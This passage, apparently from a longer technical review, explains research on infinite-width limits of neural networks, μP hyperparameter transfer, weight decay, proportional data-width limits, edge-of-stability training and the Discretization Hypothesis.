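A simple sum shows when this can work. Suppose we multiply a sum of N independent random numbers by a factor c, and the quality of the result depends only on the typical size of the product. The typical size of the sum grows as √N, so the best c is α/√N for some constant α. If the best c for N = 100 is 0.2, then α = 2, and we can predict that the best c for N = 10,000 is 0.02. Reusing 0.2 would make the product ten times too large. In a network, μP corresponds to the factor 1/√N, and the constants that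 developers tune correspond to α.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang, Hu and colleagues, measured how the best learning rate changes with width. For ReLU networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate under the standard scaling changed by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. Transformers behaved similarly, and wider networks performed better throughout training.

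Yang, Hu and colleagues then applied the method to large language models. They tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings to train a model the size of BERT-large, with 350 million parameters. The larger model outperformed the published BERT-large, and the tuning took about as much compute as one training run of BERT-large. Settings from a 40-million-parameter model gave a 6.7-billion-parameter model that outperformed the published GPT-3 of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training. Nobody had tuned the large models directly, so these comparisons do not show how close the settings were to the best possible ones.

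Some settings did not transfer, including the strength of weight decay and other regularisation. The researchers showed that μP networks have a feature-learning limit and argued informally that the best hyperparameters should therefore converge, but they did not prove that hyperparameters transfer.

### When transfer is fast enough to help

Hayou (2025) proved in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* that the best learning rate converges to a positive constant for deep networks without activation functions. To keep the proof simple, Hayou trains only the middle weight matrices.

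After the first training step, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate η, because each of the k trained matrices has changed by an amount proportional to η. As the width N increases, the initial output and the terms in η², η³ and higher powers vanish. For a single training example whose inputs have an average square of 1, the output approaches kηy, where y is the label. The best learning rate is then 1/k, or 0.25 for four matrices. At finite width, the best rate differs from this limit by about 1/√N, which is 0.03 for N = 1,000.

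Under the standard scaling, the first step changes the output in proportion to ηN, so the best learning rate for that step goes to zero as N grows. Hayou proved convergence under μP for any fixed number of steps.

Even if the best learning rate converges as width grows, it may converge too slowly for transfer to be useful. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) compares how quickly the best achievable loss and the best learning rate converge. Suppose that at width N the best achievable loss is above its infinite-width value by about N^(−p), and the best learning rate differs from its infinite-width value by about N^(−q). Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so using the slightly wrong rate raises the loss by about N^(−2q). Transfer is fast if this increase shrinks faster than the N^(−p) loss gap, which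 requires q > p/2.

With p = q = 1, a network of width 1,000 has a loss gap of about 0.001, and using its learning rate in a much wider network raises that network's loss by only about 0.000001. With q = ½, the increase is also about 0.001.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that the same condition determines whether transfer saves computation. Suppose one hyperparameter is tuned and the computation for a training run grows as N². If p = 1, direct tuning of the final model with 100 times as much computation reduces the loss gap by a factor of 6.3. Tuning a smaller model instead reduces it by a factor of 10 if q = 1, but by only 6.3 if q = ½. Under their assumptions, q is never below p/2, so with enough computation transfer is at least as good as direct tuning.

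μP does not guarantee fast transfer. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on a target that depends on a few directions of a Gaussian input. The best learning rate changed abruptly at width 8,192, and rates tuned on narrower networks were clearly worse for wider ones.

Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that the best learning rate transfers across widths in language models because most of the learning happens in a few directions that hardly depend on width. To test this, they smoothed the training path of Llama-style transformers and split each layer's updates into the few directions that reduced the loss most and the remainder. The leading directions produced most of the improvement, and their contribution was about the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks, especially late in training. On this account, the leading directions would largely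 determine the best learning rate, while extra width would improve the contribution of the others. The leading directions also mainly helped with easy examples, and the remaining ones with hard examples.

### Batches much larger than the width

In *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation for why learning rates transfer in language models. They found that an assumption behind μP fails early in training.

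Under μP, the changes in a neuron's weights should align with its inputs. Relative to their size, these changes should then affect the output √N times as much as the random initial weights do. When Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA models, this held only briefly before the ratio fell to about 1 at every width they tried.

This can happen in a single neuron with N inputs and a batch of B examples. The update to its weights is a sum of B vectors, each pointing along the input from one example. When the neuron receives an example again, that example's own vector lines up with the input and has a large effect. Each of the other B − 1 vectors is nearly perpendicular to the input and has only about 1/√N as much effect. Their effects have random signs, so together they add up to about √(B/N) times the effect of the example's own vector.

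If the width goes to infinity and the batch size stays fixed, this ratio goes to zero, as μP assumes. In the LLaMA runs, each batch contained 1,048,576 tokens and the layers had at most 6,144 inputs, so the ratio was at least 13. This calculation treats the examples as independent, but their gradients are strongly correlated early in training, which is why μP's assumption holds at first.

For Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, μP divides the learning rate η of the hidden weights by 16 when the width increases 16-fold. Once the assumption fails, this lower learning rate makes the features of wide networks change too slowly. Weight decay can correct the problem. Eventually, weight decay shrinks the weights as fast as the updates grow them, and the size of each update relative to the weights becomes proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the strength of the decay. Dividing η by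 16 therefore divides the relative update size by 4, but developers can keep it unchanged by also multiplying λ by 16.

Kosson and colleagues tested both choices on models with up to one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. The learning rate transferred well only when they increased the weight decay as they lowered the learning rate. Earlier researchers had seen this but had not noticed that it contradicts μP.

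On this account, μP helps mainly by keeping the first updates small. Developers often do this with warmup, starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace μP's learning-rate rule with an exponential warmup, though it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. A longer linear warmup was not enough.

Successful transfer is weaker evidence for the infinite-width limit than it first appears, because the recipe works in language models even though, for most of training, these models do not satisfy the assumption Yang and Hu derived it from.

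### What the usual limits leave out of scaling laws

Test loss falls along a fairly predictable power law as developers increase a model's size, training data or training computation. They use these scaling laws to help decide how large a model to train.

Simon and colleagues point out that an infinite-width limit with a fixed dataset cannot explain how the loss depends on model size. An infinitely wide network can fit every training example, so the limit gives only one loss for each dataset.

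One could try to recover this dependence by calculating corrections to the limit. Expansions around the feature-learning limit, including Bordelon and Pehlevan's, predict that the leading correction falls as 1/N. Vyas and colleagues measured the training loss after two passes over ImageNet and one over Wikitext-103, and fitted it with

loss = C·N^(−c) + D,

where C, c and D are constants. The fit was excellent, which supports the idea that the loss approaches a limit D. But the exponent c differed between the two datasets and was far from 1. Late in training, the first correction is therefore not enough.

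The standard recipe for enlarging models makes this worse, because it increases the number of training tokens in proportion to the number of parameters. At fixed depth, doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters and therefore the data. The ratio of data to width, n/N, then doubles, whereas it goes to zero in a limit with fixed data. Vyas and colleagues accordingly claim agreement across widths only for a fixed training time.

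### Limits in which data and width grow together

In a proportional limit, width and number of examples go to infinity in a fixed ratio, often along with the input dimension. A finite network then cannot simply fit everything, and its error depends on the ratio. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of scaling laws to need such joint limits, and cite 2025 work by Bordelon and Pehlevan that uses one to study hyperparameter transfer.

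Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, show what changes when the number of examples is no longer small compared with the width. They study the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. The singular values of a large random matrix fill a continuous range, called the bulk. Each training example adds a matrix that acts along a single direction, so t steps with a batch size of B affect at most Bt directions. If Bt stays fixed while the width goes to infinity, training leaves the bulk unchanged and can push only a few singular values, called outliers, beyond its edge.

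Lauditi and colleagues derived equations for when outliers leave the bulk and how they grow. Residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 were consistent with these equations. The bulk stayed in place, and the outliers grew at almost the same rate at width 256 as at width 2,048. In ImageNet classifiers and GPT language models, however, training reshaped the bulk.

They attribute the difference to the number of outputs, which is ten for CIFAR-10 but much larger for the other tasks. A simple linear model with many outputs reproduced the effect. In this model, the largest eigenvalues still converged as the width grew, which matters for transfer because they limit how high the learning rate can be before training becomes unstable.

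For the proportional limit itself, they could solve only deep networks without activation functions, which can represent only linear functions. Outliers emerged in these networks at similar times at every width under μP, but at very different times under the kernel scaling. The theory can therefore describe networks whose performance depends on width but whose best learning rate does not.

Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, keep the activation function but replace gradient descent with Bayesian inference, which averages over all weights according to how plausible they are given the data. They study networks with one hidden layer and the 1/√N scaling, and let the number of examples n and the width N grow in a fixed ratio. In this limit the data affect the distribution of the hidden weights, whereas they have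 no effect if the width grows much faster than the number of examples. With 1,500 CIFAR-10 images and 750 neurons, the weights developed clear correlations that depended on the images.

Each neuron's activations change only by order 1/N, but these changes add up over the layer, so the squared distance between the average hidden activations of two classes, such as airplanes and cars, changes by order one. Corti and colleagues found that this distance was greatest at an intermediate noise temperature, and that the peak almost disappeared when they assigned the labels at random.

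The network's average prediction is the same as that of regression with a fixed kernel, except for one constant that adjusts to the data. So features can respond to the task without giving the network much advantage over a well-tuned kernel.

The network gains more when there are enough data to constrain all its weights. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) let the width grow in proportion to the input dimension d, and the number of examples in proportion to d². The number of parameters also grows as d², so it stays comparable to the number of examples. Barbier and colleagues note that the largest language models have a similar balance of parameters and examples.

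One calculation covers a student network that learns by Bayesian inference from the outputs of a teacher with the same architecture and random weights. It gives the lowest error that any method can achieve with a given number of examples, for any fixed number of layers. With enough data, the student's hidden neurons begin to match individual neurons of the teacher. This happens abruptly, starting in the layers nearest the input and spreading to deeper ones.

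In experiments with 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons, the Bayesian network did better than a model with fixed random features, even though that model had about three times as many parameters. The measured errors supported the theory, but the sampling algorithm had started close to the teacher's weights. Algorithms that start elsewhere can get stuck at worse solutions, depending on the teacher's output weights. The theory describes only the end result of learning, not the path of gradient descent. A random teacher may also share little structure with images or text.

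### Step sizes too large for gradient flow

Many mean-field theorems assume infinitely small steps. Real training takes large ones, and this changes which solutions it can reach.

Suppose the loss is ½sθ², where the curvature s is 21. Gradient flow brings θ to zero for any positive s. Gradient descent with a learning rate of η = 0.1 multiplies θ by 1 − ηs = −1.1 at each step, so θ alternates in sign and grows in magnitude. Gradient descent is stable on this loss only if s is below 2/η, which is 20 here.

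The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which Cohen and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with gradient descent on the full dataset. The sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed near that value while the loss kept falling. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

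Training there avoids divergence because the curvature of the loss varies with the network's parameters. When the parameter in the example oscillates between u and −u, it adds ½su² to the average loss. This extra loss is smaller where s is smaller, so the oscillation pushes the other parameters towards flatter regions. A later model by Cohen and colleagues describes the smoothed path as gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature. Its predictions closely match the training of realistic networks for several optimisers, as long as each step uses the full dataset. Researchers have not yet fully extended it to small batches.

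Infinite-width limits are compatible with large training steps. Yang and Hu's equations for the limit use steps of finite size, and Vyas and colleagues found that sharpness changed in nearly the same way during training on CIFAR-5m in networks of different widths. Only the results that replace gradient descent with gradient flow miss the edge of stability.

### Heads, experts and optimisers

The limit of a transformer depends on which of its sizes grow, such as the number of attention heads or the size of each head. Vyas and colleagues kept the number of heads fixed, so the size of each head grew with the width, whereas in the Llama 3.1 models it does not.

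An attention head compares two positions by taking the dot product of two vectors. Developers usually divide the result by the square root of the head size, which is right for random vectors. If training aligns the vectors, however, the dot product grows in proportion to the head size, so increasing the head size from 64 to 256 would double the score under the usual rule. *Tensor Programs V* therefore divides by the head size itself.

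Many recent language models also contain mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to only a few of many small networks, called experts. The number of experts, their size and the share of them that each token uses can all change with scale. Simon and colleagues consider it an open question how these limits interact.

How the learning rate should scale with width also depends on the optimiser. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate η per step, however small its gradient is. Under μP, the weights between hidden layers of width N should move by only about 1/N per step, so their learning rate must fall as 1/N with Adam but stays constant with SGD.

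Results for one optimiser may not hold for another. Ghosh and colleagues found that with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, the improvement in the loss was spread over many more directions than with Adam, so their explanation for fast transfer may apply less well to Muon. But Kosson and colleagues expect Muon to avoid the changing alignment that causes problems for μP.

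### Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones?

Simon and colleagues think most practical networks may be noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis and compare it to solving a differential equation on a grid. A wider and deeper network would come closer to an ideal infinite network, just as a finer grid gives a more accurate solution, but both take more computation.

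If the hypothesis is right, finite size generally makes a network worse, and its only advantage is saving data, time, memory and computation. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit that only finite size can provide would refute the hypothesis. They have not yet made the hypothesis precise.

Much of the evidence fits the hypothesis. In single-pass training under μP, narrower networks performed systematically worse than wider ones. In the noisy-label experiment of Vyas and colleagues, however, some narrow ensembles did better than wide ones. That experiment used repeated passes over a small dataset with many wrong labels, which wide networks overfit. Stopping training earlier or adding regularisation might have the same benefit as using narrower networks, so the experiment does not meet the condition for refuting the hypothesis.

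Feature learning under the 1/√N scaling is a stronger candidate for a benefit of finite width. An infinitely wide network with this scaling and a fixed dataset cannot learn features, while the networks that Barbier and colleagues study, whose width is proportional to the input dimension, can recover the teacher's neurons. Finite width clearly helps here, but an infinitely wide network can also learn features if it uses μP. Barbier and colleagues say it is not entirely clear whether finite width improves the predictions of Bayesian networks over their kernel limit.

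Kosson and colleagues pose the most serious challenge because they studied language models trained in a realistic way. In their experiments, the ratio of batch size to width determined how the learning rate should scale, and the limit behind μP sets this ratio to zero. Widening a network at a fixed batch size would eventually make μP's assumption hold, but the resulting network would not resemble the models developers train.

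Kosson and colleagues' results do not refute the Discretization Hypothesis, because they do not show that narrow networks have an advantage. Real networks could still approximate a limit in which batch size, data and width grow together. Simon and colleagues allow for such joint limits, which makes their hypothesis more plausible but also harder to test, since a defender can always propose another limit when a network does not match the first.
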